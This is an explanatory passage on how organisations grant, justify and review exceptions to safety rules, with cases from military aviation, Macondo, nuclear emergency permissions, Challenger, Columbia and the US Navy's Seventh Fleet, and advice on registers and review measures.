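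If no scanner is available anywhere, the approver should next ask how much of the flying needs this helicopter. Perhaps only 80 of the 200 hours are casualty flights, and the rest is training that crews could do in another aircraft. Limiting the waiver to casualty flights cuts the added risk from 4 to 1.6 in 10,000. Suppose the camera checks would halve the remaining risk, to 0.8 in 10,000. Two checks at £500 each would cost £1,000 for a reduction worth £640, which again is not grossly disproportionate. The approval should be conditional on both measures, and on grounding the helicopter if the camera shows a crack.

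Under *RA 1210*, people should face the remaining risk only for a defined benefit, and the risk should be in proportion to that benefit. Suppose that without the helicopter there is a one in ten chance over the four months that a casualty will die for lack of transport. That is 0.1 expected deaths, compared with 0.0003 from the added risk to four people for 80 hours. This gives the duty holder a strong reason to accept the risk and the regulator a strong reason to approve the exception. Even if all 200 hours were casualty flights and no useful check existed, the full risk of 4 in 10,000 would probably be justified.

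The same risk of 4 in 10,000 would be unacceptable if the squadron wanted the hours only for training it could do in another aircraft, because the crew would be taking the risk for almost no benefit. A regulator therefore cannot publish a single figure below which every waiver passes. *RA 1210* similarly states that an urgent operational need can make a risk tolerable when a less urgent need would not.

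The hardest requests are often those with weak evidence and a real need. If the engineers can't defend their estimate but casualties are waiting, the authority could approve 40 hours with a camera check for cracks at the end, then review the results before allowing more. A short waiver limits the damage from a bad estimate but doesn't improve the estimate. If the check often misses cracks, a clean result is not a good reason to allow more hours.

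The Military Aviation Authority does not allow a cost-benefit calculation to be the sole basis for an ALARP decision, and it reminds duty holders that only a court can finally settle, after an accident, whether they were right. These calculations are most useful for showing which assumption the decision depends on. For the helicopter, it is the engineers' estimate of how fast cracks grow.

### The Macondo cement plug

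The Minerals Management Service, which then regulated American offshore drilling, decided a request very differently in April 2010. BP had finished drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the Deepwater Horizon rig was to seal it and leave so that BP could return later to produce the oil. One of the seals was a cement plug in the upper part of the well. The Service normally required such a plug to be no more than 1,000 feet (300 metres) below the sea floor. On 16 April BP asked to set it about 3,300 feet (1,000 metres) below the sea floor.

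*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, says that an official approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes. BP made the request because it wanted to fit the lockdown sleeve last, to avoid damaging it, and wanted room below it to hang about 3,000 feet of pipe, whose weight would push the sleeve into position. The sleeve holds the top of the well's steel lining in place. The official was persuaded after speaking to BP. The regulations allowed a different procedure only if it was at least as safe as the standard one, and the commission could not tell what the official had done, if anything, to check that.

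Four days later the well blew out, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The crew had not yet set the plug. Under BP's plan, they first had to replace the heavy drilling mud above the approved depth with seawater. The weight of the mud had been holding back the oil and gas. As the crew removed it, the well came to depend on the cement at the bottom, which was not sealing. The approved depth required removing about 2,300 feet more mud than a plug at the usual limit would have.

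The commission listed the deep plug among decisions that had increased the risk, and found that BP had other ways to protect and fit the sleeve. So the approval contributed, though probably not decisively. The commission gave more weight to the failed cement, to a pressure test that BP and the rig's crew misread, and to BP's choice to remove the mud before putting another barrier in the well. If the official had insisted on 1,000 feet, BP could still have removed the mud first. BP also kept changing the procedure until the day of the blowout, and the commission found no evidence that anyone formally assessed the risk of those changes.

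A better exceptions process could not have caught BP's badly conducted pressure test, because no regulation required the test and BP therefore never had to request an exception.

The request shows why the choice of route matters. The American test of equal or better safety is close to the British test for an alternative means of compliance. BP's finished plug might have passed the British test, since BP proposed a longer plug to make up for the greater depth. But the well was more dangerous while the crew was preparing to set the plug, and the British rules would have required a waiver for any added risk to life, even for a few hours. BP would have had to assess that risk, and a named person would have had to accept it.

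The speed of the approval is only weak evidence of a poor review. An official who already understood the effects of a change could reasonably approve it in 90 minutes, and the Nimrod's safety case took years and still missed the fire risk. BP explained how to fit the sleeve, but the official also needed to know what would hold back the oil after the mud came out and before the plug went in. The well would depend on the emergency valves on the sea floor and the cement at the bottom, and BP had not yet pumped that cement.

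## Departing from a rule when there is no time to ask

Britain's Military Aviation Authority aims to decide a waiver request within six weeks, but a pilot with smoke in the cockpit may have ten minutes. An organisation can prepare for this by settling an exception in advance, or by letting someone on the spot depart from the rule and justify it afterwards. Settling it in advance is usually safer because nobody has to weigh the risk under pressure, but it works only for foreseen problems.

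### The minimum equipment list

An airliner has thousands of parts, and small ones fail all the time. Airlines and regulators therefore use a minimum equipment list, which sets out the faults an aircraft may fly with and the conditions for doing so. Without one, airlines would have to cancel flights over faults as minor as a broken reading light, or let captains decide for themselves what they could do without, in which case some would leave with faults that mattered.

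The regulator first approves a master list for the aircraft type. Each airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser, and the regulator approves that too. Any equipment that affects airworthiness must work unless it is on the list. An aircraft can typically leave without its weather radar, for example, if forecasters expect no thunderstorms on the route. Some entries also require mechanics to disconnect the faulty part or the crew to follow an extra procedure.

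In the United States, each entry has a repair category:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the entry specifies, such as a number of flights |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

The repair period starts at midnight after the crew records the fault, so an airline has until the end of Thursday to fix a category B fault recorded on Monday. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets many airlines extend B or C deadlines themselves, but not A or D deadlines, if they report the extension within 24 hours. Each entry is in effect a waiver that the regulator has granted in advance for a class of cases, much as a rule owner in the US Air Force does by labelling a rule T-3.

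Suppose the radar fails at the gate with 180 passengers aboard. Without a list, the captain, the mechanic and the airline's controller would have to agree on whether the flight was safe enough, and all three would know what a cancellation costs. With a list, they only have to check the entry and the weather forecast. The people who decided how much the radar mattered did so long before, with no flight waiting. The captain may still refuse an aircraft that the list allows, and a manager could pressure a captain who does. But pressing the captain to accept an unlisted fault would be pointless, because the captain's consent would not make the flight legal.

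The list works less well when people misread the fault. In August 2008 a Spanair crew in Madrid returned to the gate because the heater on an air-temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should have been off. Mechanics disconnected it and released the aircraft, since the list allowed flight without the heater if the crew expected no icing. The crew then forgot to extend the flaps, the alarm for that mistake did not sound, and 154 people died in the crash. Spanish investigators thought one faulty relay might explain both the heater problem and the silent alarm, but could not confirm it. The list covered a heater that would not work, but this one was running at the wrong time, possibly because of a more serious fault.

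Some rules set the grounds for an exception in advance but leave staff to judge each case when it arises. American nuclear plants limit their workers' hours, but can waive most of those limits under a rule reproduced on FindLaw. A shift manager or senior site manager must find that the waiver is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure. A supervisor must also assess the worker face to face and be reasonably sure that he or she can still do the job safely. The listed grounds do not include a late maintenance schedule, even if the delay is costly.

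### Three permissions for emergencies

Regulators have to write a more general permission for unforeseen dangers. American pilots have one in *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. Nuclear operators have one in two paragraphs of section 50.54 of the eCFR, and British military aviation has one in a sentence of the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA01*.

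| | US pilot | US nuclear operator | UK military aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | An emergency in which action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety | Safety, environmental protection or an operational imperative demands it |
| Who decides | The pilot in command | At least a licensed senior operator, before the action | Not stated |
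| Limit | Only as far as the emergency requires | The action is reasonable, and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent | The person can offer "a convincing case" in retrospect |
| Report | In writing, if the regulator asks | Within an hour, then in writing within 60 days | No deadline stated |

The pilot's permission is the simplest, which suits someone who may be alone and busy. US rules normally limit aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. A pilot with a fire on board may fly faster to reach a runway, but may not break rules that have no bearing on the fire. Other pilots may be relying on the aircraft to stay on its agreed route, so the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance to tell controllers as soon as possible and get a new one. A stricter rule also requires airline pilots to send a written report within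 ten days of returning to base, even if nobody asks for one.

Until 1983, American nuclear operators had no permission to depart from a rule when there was no time to ask. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed giving them this permission, it cited an example from the Three Mile Island accident (NRC, 1982). The operators needed to close off tanks of water held under nitrogen pressure, because the gas could otherwise have entered the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this when the plant was licensed, and its technical specifications (the detailed operating limits in the licence) prohibited closing off the tanks at the reactor's pressure at the time.

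A review group had recommended that any departure should require the agreement of the most senior NRC official available. The NRC rejected this, partly because there would be no time. It also argued that requiring its agreement would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the NRC, whose staff on site might not be qualified to judge. The permission to depart from a rule does not apply if there is time to amend the licence.

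Under the eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the company must report any such departure from the technical specifications within an hour. The written report required by the eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* must cover the causes, the times, the equipment that could have done the same job, and any similar events the company knows of at the plant. The NRC has kept this permission to depart in Part 53 of the eCFR, its new rules for advanced reactors. It affirmed those rules on 25 March 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*.

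The British permission is much looser. It does not require the danger to be immediate or the person to look for a way to comply first, and it names nobody to make the decision or hear the case. Operators who believe they cannot comply with a regulation must notify the authority, but *MAA01* sets no deadline for doing so. The looseness has some merit, because military flying is varied and a narrow condition might exclude a good reason. But the permission also covers operational imperatives, which are a different kind of reason from an emergency.

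### When the mission counts as the emergency

A pilot who speeds to a runway, or an operator who shuts off a tank of nitrogen, breaks a rule to reduce a danger. An operational imperative instead lets a commander accept more danger to achieve something else. *MAA01* says that when a unit cannot comply with the regulations, it may not be appropriate to stop flying immediately. The operational commander may continue if the benefits of that specific activity outweigh a high remaining risk, provided the risk is already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If time and security allow, the commander should assess the risk with the duty holder and discuss it with the regulator.

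*MAA01* extends this to preparation. A duty holder preparing forces for a specific operation may judge, in discussion with the regulator and the future commander, that the training is essential to it, and should also consider other ways of providing the capability. This is sensible, because crews who have never practised a dangerous manoeuvre may be in more danger when they first need it. But most military training prepares for some operation, so the provision would cover nearly all of it unless "specific" is read strictly.

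The regulator can issue a prohibit notice to stop an activity whose risk it considers intolerable and not ALARP, even if the activity breaks no rule. The notice stays in force during an appeal. *MAA01* does not say whether a commander's operational imperative could override the notice.

Under American nuclear law, a plant may depart from its licence for national security only in an emergency established by an act of Congress or a presidential order, and only to meet objectives that the national command authority has passed on through the NRC. The plant manager cannot declare such an emergency. A commander in the field could hardly wait for an act or order of that kind, but someone more senior could at least define in advance which operations justify departing from a rule.

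Even careful commanders will make mistakes if they have to pick out rare emergencies from many ordinary difficulties. Suppose a rule gets in a unit's way 1,000 times, and 10 of those occasions are real emergencies. The commander recognises all 10, but also mistakes about 50 of the other 990 (5 per cent) for emergencies. If the commander departs from the rule each time, only about one in six departures is justified.

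Mission pressure also differs from a fire in that it doesn't end. In 2017 two US Navy destroyers, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, more than five times the share it had reported two years earlier. The Navy kept sending out ships with lapsed certifications over a period when it had plenty of time to decide otherwise. The certifications covered many skills besides avoiding collisions, so the 37 per cent figure doesn't show what caused the accidents.

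A commander can test the case for departing from a rule by asking what would happen if the crew landed or stopped. If the crew would be safe and only the mission would suffer, the commander may still have good reason to go on, but should justify the decision by the value of the mission and name the person who accepts the risk. If the same need arises again a month later, there has been time to apply for a waiver.

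### Authority that moves to the skilled

People need to be competent to use permissions like these. The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts observed that authority on aircraft carriers moved to skilled people at busy times. La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) later distinguished these busy times from emergencies, such as a fire on deck. In an emergency, people took assigned roles and carried out a rehearsed response, so authority shifted less than it did at busy times.

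Both states depended on training that few civilian organisations would pay for. Much of a carrier's crew is very young, and people rotate out continually, so training never stops. The crew practises together for months before a deployment. Sailors have to qualify for a job before they do it unsupervised, so their colleagues know whose judgement to trust. Without similar training and qualification, authority in a crisis may pass to whoever is most confident.

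Views within the NRC have differed on who should make the decision. In 1982 one of its commissioners, Victor Gilinsky, wanted it to be a senior operator, who would know the reasons for the technical specifications, because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on them. But the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explained that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available. They need not hold an operator's licence or get the agreement of anyone who does.

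On a carrier, authority can move down to the expert, whereas under the NRC's reading it moves up the hierarchy, possibly to someone who knows less about the reactor. But that reading keeps one clear chain of command, and a senior manager may know more about what is happening outside the control room. A security-plan template from the nuclear industry required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree. This seems better when the operator is already in the room, because it adds the operator's knowledge of the reactor and takes perhaps a minute.

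### Why anyone may stop but few may continue

Many companies that do hazardous work give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks unsafe, but very few let every worker continue a job against a rule. Part of the reason is that, as with the resin plant's tanker deliveries, a needless restart could do far more harm than a needless stop. The number of people who can decide also matters. If each of ten workers independently has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a particular danger, the chance that at least one will notice it and be able to stop the job is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If any of the ten could authorise continuing, and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous job acceptable, the chance that at least one would approve it would also be 89 per cent.

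Workers watch one another rather than judging independently, and if nobody objects, each may conclude that nothing is wrong. They also use their authority to intervene less often than companies hope. In a survey by Phillip Ragain and colleagues (2011), employees reported stepping in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Senior staff also hesitate. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline system they shared with it. Their managers could have shut down production sooner, but a shutdown was expensive.

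Giving everyone the right to stop also assumes that stopping is safe. It is safe in most lifting jobs, but not in a chemical reactor halfway through a batch, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. The NRC's enforcement guidance therefore lets it agree not to enforce a technical specification that a nuclear plant has unexpectedly and temporarily breached, if complying would force a shutdown that disturbs the reactor and brings no safety benefit. This is separate from the emergency permission, because the plant has time to ask.

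The organisation has to tell workers what the safe state is for each task. In the middle of a chemical batch, the safe state might be with the feed stopped but the cooling and the stirrer still running. A worker who knows only that "anyone can stop the job" might switch off all three.

### Judging the decision afterwards

All three permissions depend on someone reviewing the decision later, which is hard to do fairly when the reviewer knows the outcome. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the anaesthetic care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

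The bias can also make a reckless departure that ends well look like initiative, and if nobody reports it, no one examines it. The American nuclear rule partly addresses this by requiring a report of every emergency departure from the technical specifications, including successful ones. A private pilot has to send a written report only if the FAA asks for one, which is less likely when the flight landed without damage.

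Reviewers can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing how much time people had to decide. In January 2009 a US Airways jet lost thrust in both engines over New York after hitting geese, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. In simulators, some pilots who turned back immediately after the bird strike reached a runway. When investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and choosing what to do, the attempt failed. The checklist was written for engine failure at high altitude, where a crew would have time to work through it. Sullenberger started the aircraft's auxiliary generator before reaching that step in the checklist, and the investigators concluded that this had helped.

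The other difficulty is that people fear being blamed for breaking a rule. The NRC observed in 1982 that companies had been reluctant to take emergency actions their licences restricted. People who break a rule have to explain why, whereas following it gives them some defence even if an accident results. If people expect punishment for an honest misjudgement, some will comply when they shouldn't, and others will depart from the rule and not report it.

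The NRC responded by promising to penalise a departure only if it was unreasonable in all the circumstances, even if its own staff would have chosen differently. It admitted in its proposal that it gave no standards for deciding this, so operators had to place considerable trust in the NRC. The wording of the rule gives them some further protection. The test is whether an action within the licence was "immediately apparent", so an alternative that an engineer finds after a month of study does not count against the operator.

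The British test requires anyone who departs from a rule to make a convincing case for doing so. That seems too harsh for a crew member who had seconds to prevent a crash, but about right for a commander who chose to continue a mission. The commander usually had longer to think, was exposing other people to the risk, and can reasonably be expected to have written down the reasons at the time.

Suppose an operator at the resin plant cannot get through to the control room and takes extra cooling water anyway, although the other reactor shares the supply. The reviewer should first see only the temperatures and alarms up to the moment the operator opened the valve, and decide whether a competent operator could reasonably have done the same. The reviewer should learn what happened to the other reactor only after making that decision. If the operator could not get through because the telephone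 was dead, the plant needs to repair it whatever the reviewer decides about the operator.

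## Reviewing exceptions before they become normal

A waiver that someone considered carefully in January may still be in force in December, when nobody remembers the reasons for it and the organisation has approved dozens more. Even if every decision was sensible, the exceptions can gradually weaken the safety limit, so somebody has to review them together.

### How a limit wears away

People tend to treat each success as proof that an exception is safe. Suppose a fleet breaks a rule on six flights and all six land. At the 95 per cent confidence level used in the rule of three, those flights cannot rule out a 39 per cent chance of disaster on the next one. They also do little to settle whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the kind of difference engineers argue about, because six safe flights would happen 94 per cent of the time at the higher risk and more than 99.9 per cent of the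 time at the lower.

The last exception also tends to become the starting point for the next. If the squadron that had to scan a helicopter part every 500 flying hours gets approval for 550, it may next ask for only a tenth more than that. Five increases of a tenth, including the first, would bring the interval to 805 hours, 61 per cent over the limit, though probably nobody would have approved 805 at the start. An approver can prevent this by comparing every request with the original limit.

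The first applicant for an exception had to show that it was safe, but once everyone is used to it, anyone who objects may have to show that it is dangerous. Approvers also usually see one request at a time, so nobody adds up the risks.

### Six waivers before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

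The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes the history of the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters. From December 1982, NASA classed them as a part without backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 a booster came back from a flight with damage to the second ring in its nozzle joint, which meant that the first had failed. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of NASA's booster project, placed a "launch constraint" on later flights, a formal hold that someone had to lift before each launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

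According to NASA's record of the problem, the first of these waivers was justified because a leak test would confirm that the second ring was in place, and because O-rings had survived erosion in small-scale tests. Relying on the second ring was odd, since damage to a second ring had led to the constraint.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked a similar argument. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a sealing ring a third of the way through. NASA counted this as a safety factor of three because tests suggested that the ring would fail only if the damage went much deeper. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its first load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA had counted flights with damaged rings as successes, but they were closer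 to warnings.

Two more senior managers, Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle's programme manager, did not know about the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone and that the review records would show it, but the Rogers Commission found nothing about the O-rings in the readiness papers for that flight.

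### Vaughan's explanation and the objection to it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept, in small steps, something they would once have rejected. In her account, Mulloy broke no rule by lifting the constraint, because NASA's procedures allowed it. The engineers studied each new piece of damage, found a reason to accept it, and from then on expected damage of that kind. This conclusion is uncomfortable for anyone designing an exceptions process, because people at NASA had largely followed theirs.

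The main objection to Vaughan's account is that some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that they could lose a shuttle. The night before the launch, with a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C), Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a call that they opposed flying so far below the temperatures in their data. The company first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), but its managers reversed this although the engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, a senior NASA manager on the call, testified that he had decided not to tell the programme manager about the discussion. Vaughan's critics therefore see the launch as a decision by identifiable managers under schedule pressure, and they think that attributing it to cultural drift excuses those managers.

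The objection applies more to the night before the launch than to the six waivers. Boisjoly testified that tests had given him a "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal circumstances, meaning conditions covered by Thiokol's data. So even an engineer who opposed the launch had accepted flights with an imperfect seal. Vaughan's account helps explain why the shuttle was still flying with a known fault in January 1986, but is less convincing on why managers overrode the people who knew that fault best.

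The two explanations also call for different safeguards. If the danger is drift, an outsider should regularly compare current practice with the original limit. If managers are overriding warnings, engineers need a way to take an objection past them, and someone should record who decided and who disagreed.

### The waivers that *Columbia* flew with

Seventeen years later NASA had far more waivers and knew less about them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 5,396 hazards on the shuttle's list of critical items. NASA had rated 4,222 of them in the most serious categories, for failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. About three in four of those (3,233) had waivers.

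NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part. More than 36 per cent of the 3,233 waivers had gone ten years without a review. Waivers left unreviewed for that long are really exemptions, and nobody knows whether their conditions still hold.

No one was responsible for working out the total risk. Boeing analysed the hazards of separate systems, but since 2001 the shuttle programme had not required it to analyse the vehicle as a whole. The waivers were in a database that only the most expert users could search effectively. The independent authority the board recommended would still have inherited the backlog.

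Foam strikes like the one that destroyed *Columbia* became normal through flight reviews, not through that list of waivers. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a piece of foam hit a booster. It came from the same part of the fuel tank as the piece that later struck *Columbia*. Managers approved the next flight anyway, using an argument that the leader of *Columbia*'s mission management team later called "lousy". That flight landed safely, and the readiness review for *Columbia* did not discuss the October strike. The problem database made the pattern harder to see because it included only the strikes that managers had declared anomalies.

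### Expired certifications in the Seventh Fleet

Before its two fatal collisions in 2017, the US Navy's Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, had a formal process for exceptions. A crew needed a separate certification for each kind of task, such as navigation or surface warfare. If one expired and the crew could not quickly renew it, the captain wrote a "risk assessment mitigation plan", which was in effect a waiver. The plan was supposed to set out the added risk, the precautions and how the crew would regain the certification. The Navy expected such lapses to be rare.

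According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one expired certification, and there was a plan for each lapse. The share of certifications that crews had completed fell from 93 per cent in 2014 to 62 per cent in 2016. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), the share of expired certifications for cruisers and destroyers rose from 7 per cent in January 2015 to 37 per cent in June 2017. Over two-thirds of the expired certifications had lapsed at least five months earlier.

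Cruisers and destroyers in the fleet spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016, which left less time to train and recertify. More certifications lapsed, so captains wrote more plans. The U.S. Navy found that most of these plans just listed missed training or staff shortages and gave a date for catching up. Staff at headquarters took the plans to mean that the ships were available, and none of them recognised the combined risk.

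Safe voyages then seemed to justify the earlier decisions. A separate review for the Secretary of the Navy, quoted by Defense News (2017), described the reasoning as "if the operation was a success, then the risk assumed must have been appropriate". That review also borrowed Vaughan's idea. The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* raised the same objection, arguing that such abstract language excused the senior leaders who had made the decisions.

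The Navy cancelled all the plans in October 2017 and assessed the ships directly. The U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019) reported that 15 of the 18 ships based in Japan were ready for sea, and that the other three had to stay in port for training and maintenance. Headquarters could not have identified those three from the plans, because almost every ship had one. Someone must now notify a four-star fleet commander of any operation outside the surface force's guidance.

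### How hindsight affects the three cases

Investigators of all three accidents worked backwards from the disaster, so they were bound to notice the exceptions that came before it. They had no comparison group of organisations with as many exceptions but no accident.

CNN (2017) reported GAO's finding that 8 of the 11 Navy cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired certifications in areas including seamanship. Anyone who picked two of the 11 at random would have found lapses on both about half the time, so the lapses on the two ships in the fatal collisions are weak evidence that lapses contributed to the collisions. The two ships do seem to have been worse than average. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) gives GAO's count as ten out of ten certifications expired on the *Fitzgerald* and six out of ten on the *John S. McCain*, though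 the Navy objected to the findings.

Valid certifications might not have helped much either. The U.S. Navy found that all four ships in that year's serious accidents had passed their navigation certification. In February 2017 the *Fitzgerald*'s assessors noted poor communication with the bridge in most of the exercises, but left the pattern out of their summary. But all four ships' surface-warfare certifications were nine to seventeen months out of date. The exercises for that certification were harder and required some teamwork between the bridge and the combat centre, so they might have revealed the weakness.

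The shuttle also had thousands of waivers on its successful flights, so their number cannot explain why *Columbia* was lost. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that *Challenger*'s managers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, but the commission knew in hindsight which facts mattered. Before the launch, the O-rings were one worry among many.

Warnings written before the accidents are better evidence, because these critics saw the limits eroding without knowing how things would end. Boisjoly wrote his six months before *Challenger*'s last flight. A committee reported in 1988 that NASA had no consistent criteria for granting waivers, and in 1999 another team found faults in how NASA tracked them. GAO reported in 2015 that the ships in Japan had no dedicated training periods. However, nobody has counted how many similar warnings were not followed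 by an accident. The three cases are good evidence that organisations can lose track of their exceptions, but weaker evidence of how much that contributed to each accident.

### How open exceptions add up

If an organisation approves ten new exceptions a month and each lasts four months, the number open at any time settles at 10 × 4 = 40. If renewals stretch the average life to twelve months, it settles at 10 × 12 = 120. Approvers don't have to be especially lax for this to happen. If they renew two out of every three exceptions that reach an end date, each time for another four months, the average life is 4 ÷ (1 − ⅔) = 12 months.

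Suppose also that each open exception adds an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident. With 40 open all year, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.4 per cent.

With 120 exceptions open, the chance of an accident in a given year is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. The expected rate therefore rises from one accident in about 250 years to one in about 84. A manager who watched only new approvals would see ten a month throughout and conclude that nothing had changed.

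The real increase is likely to be larger, because exceptions can interact, as they did when two managers at the resin plant each disabled one barrier against the same explosion. Tripling the number of exceptions from 40 to 120 raises the number of possible pairs about ninefold, from 780 (40 × 39 ÷ 2) to 7,140.

If one pair of exceptions in 1,000 removes two barriers against the same hazard, 40 exceptions would contain 0.78 dangerous pairs on average, and 120 would contain about 7. If each dangerous pair adds a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident, tripling the number of exceptions raises the total yearly chance, including the separate risks, nearly sevenfold, from about 1.2 per cent to about 8 per cent. The rate of dangerous pairs is invented, and a plant that checked for conflicts before each approval would have fewer of them.

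Exceptions also tend to cluster, because one cause can produce several. A ship too busy to train for one certification is probably too busy to train for the others. Barriers can fail together for a similar reason. Leveson and colleagues point out that the failure of *Challenger*'s first O-ring led to the failure of the second, and that managers' trust in the backup had made them more willing to launch.

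### What to put in a register

To add up its exceptions, an organisation needs them all in one list. Each entry in the register should give the rule, the departure, the reason and the conditions, and name the rule owner and the risk owner. It should also record the date when the departure first began, the original end date, every renewal, any dissent and the barriers that the departure weakens. Here is part of a register for the resin plant:

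| Exception | First granted | Renewals | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm test overdue on Reactor 1 | February | 3 | Warning of overheating |
| One operator at night instead of two | March | 2 | Response to overheating |
| Standby cooling pump away for repair | June | 0 | Cooling of both reactors |
| Tanker hose past its inspection date | June | 0 | Protection against spills |

The first three exceptions all make it harder to stop Reactor 1 from overheating. If the cooling fails one night, there is no standby pump, the alarm may not sound and the only operator may be at the other end of the unit. Sorting the list by hazard shows this connection, which sorting by rule or department would hide because the exceptions concern different rules and may have come from three different departments.

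A register holds only the exceptions that somebody asked for, so it won't include departures that workers make without permission. It also has to be easy to search. NASA had the information about its waivers, but few decision-makers could get at it.

### Six measures and how people can game them

| Measure | What it can reveal | How people can game it | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number open | Exceptions are piling up | Put several departures in one entry | Count departures, not forms |
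| Age | A temporary departure has become permanent | Close an entry and open an identical one | Count from the day the departure began |
| Renewals | Repairs or training keep slipping | Ask for a very long first period | Compare the period with the time the work needs |
| Refusal rate | Approvers may be agreeing to everything | Refuse a few trivial or hopeless requests | Have an outsider judge a sample again |
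| Repeats against one rule | The rule may not fit the work, or one unit may be avoiding it | Cite a different rule each time | Group the entries by hazard as well |
| Combined risk by activity | Several exceptions weaken the same protection | Use low estimates, or divide one activity into several | Have someone outside the unit make the estimate |

The number of open exceptions is the easiest figure to misread. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reported that after the *Columbia* accident NASA cut its waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of those it removed were duplicates, or covered parts that NASA had redesigned or no longer flew. Removing them helped managers see the waivers that mattered, but did not reduce the shuttle's risk in proportion. A single type of problem could also produce hundreds of waivers. An organisation should therefore record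 why each exception closed, and report separately how many closed because somebody fixed the problem.

An exception's age is best read together with its number of renewals. An eleven-month-old exception that has never been renewed may be waiting for a part that everyone knew at approval would take a year to make. One that has been renewed monthly ten times suggests that people keep promising a repair that never happens. Average age can also hide the oldest exceptions. If 90 exceptions are one month old and 10 are ten years old, the average is about 13 months.

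There is no correct refusal rate. An approver who grants every request may be careless, or may be dealing with experienced applicants who ask only when they have a good case. Useful advice beforehand also lowers the rate, because people drop weak requests or improve them. The register should therefore count withdrawn requests and those granted with stricter conditions. A more direct test is to submit an occasional made-up request with a serious flaw, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. If approvers grant it, the organisation learns that its review can miss serious flaws, which a refusal rate cannot show.

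Combined risk is the measure closest to what the organisation cares about, but it depends on the least reliable estimates. A unit that wants an exception has a reason to estimate its risk low, and adding up 40 low estimates gives a low total that looks precise. When the estimates are poor, it is safer to count how many working barriers remain against each hazard, because people can usually agree on whether an alarm is working even when they disagree about whether a risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

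The organisation should not pay managers for reducing any of these figures, the way BP paid them for reducing the injury rate at Texas City. A unit that is offered a bonus for having few exceptions can earn it by closing them properly, but also by departing from the rules without asking for permission.

### Running the review

Someone who did not approve the exceptions should review the register on fixed dates, perhaps monthly, and have the authority to end an exception early. The dates should be fixed because people's attention fades. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA's vigilance to be high after the accident and then decline, as it had before.

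The approver can make the review easier by writing down at the start which observation would end the exception, because people find it harder to dismiss a warning sign they chose beforehand. For the helicopter with the overdue scan, that observation was a crack visible on camera. If NASA had written "any further damage to a second O-ring" on its first waiver in 1985, managers could still have argued for continuing, but they would have had to argue against their own earlier standard.

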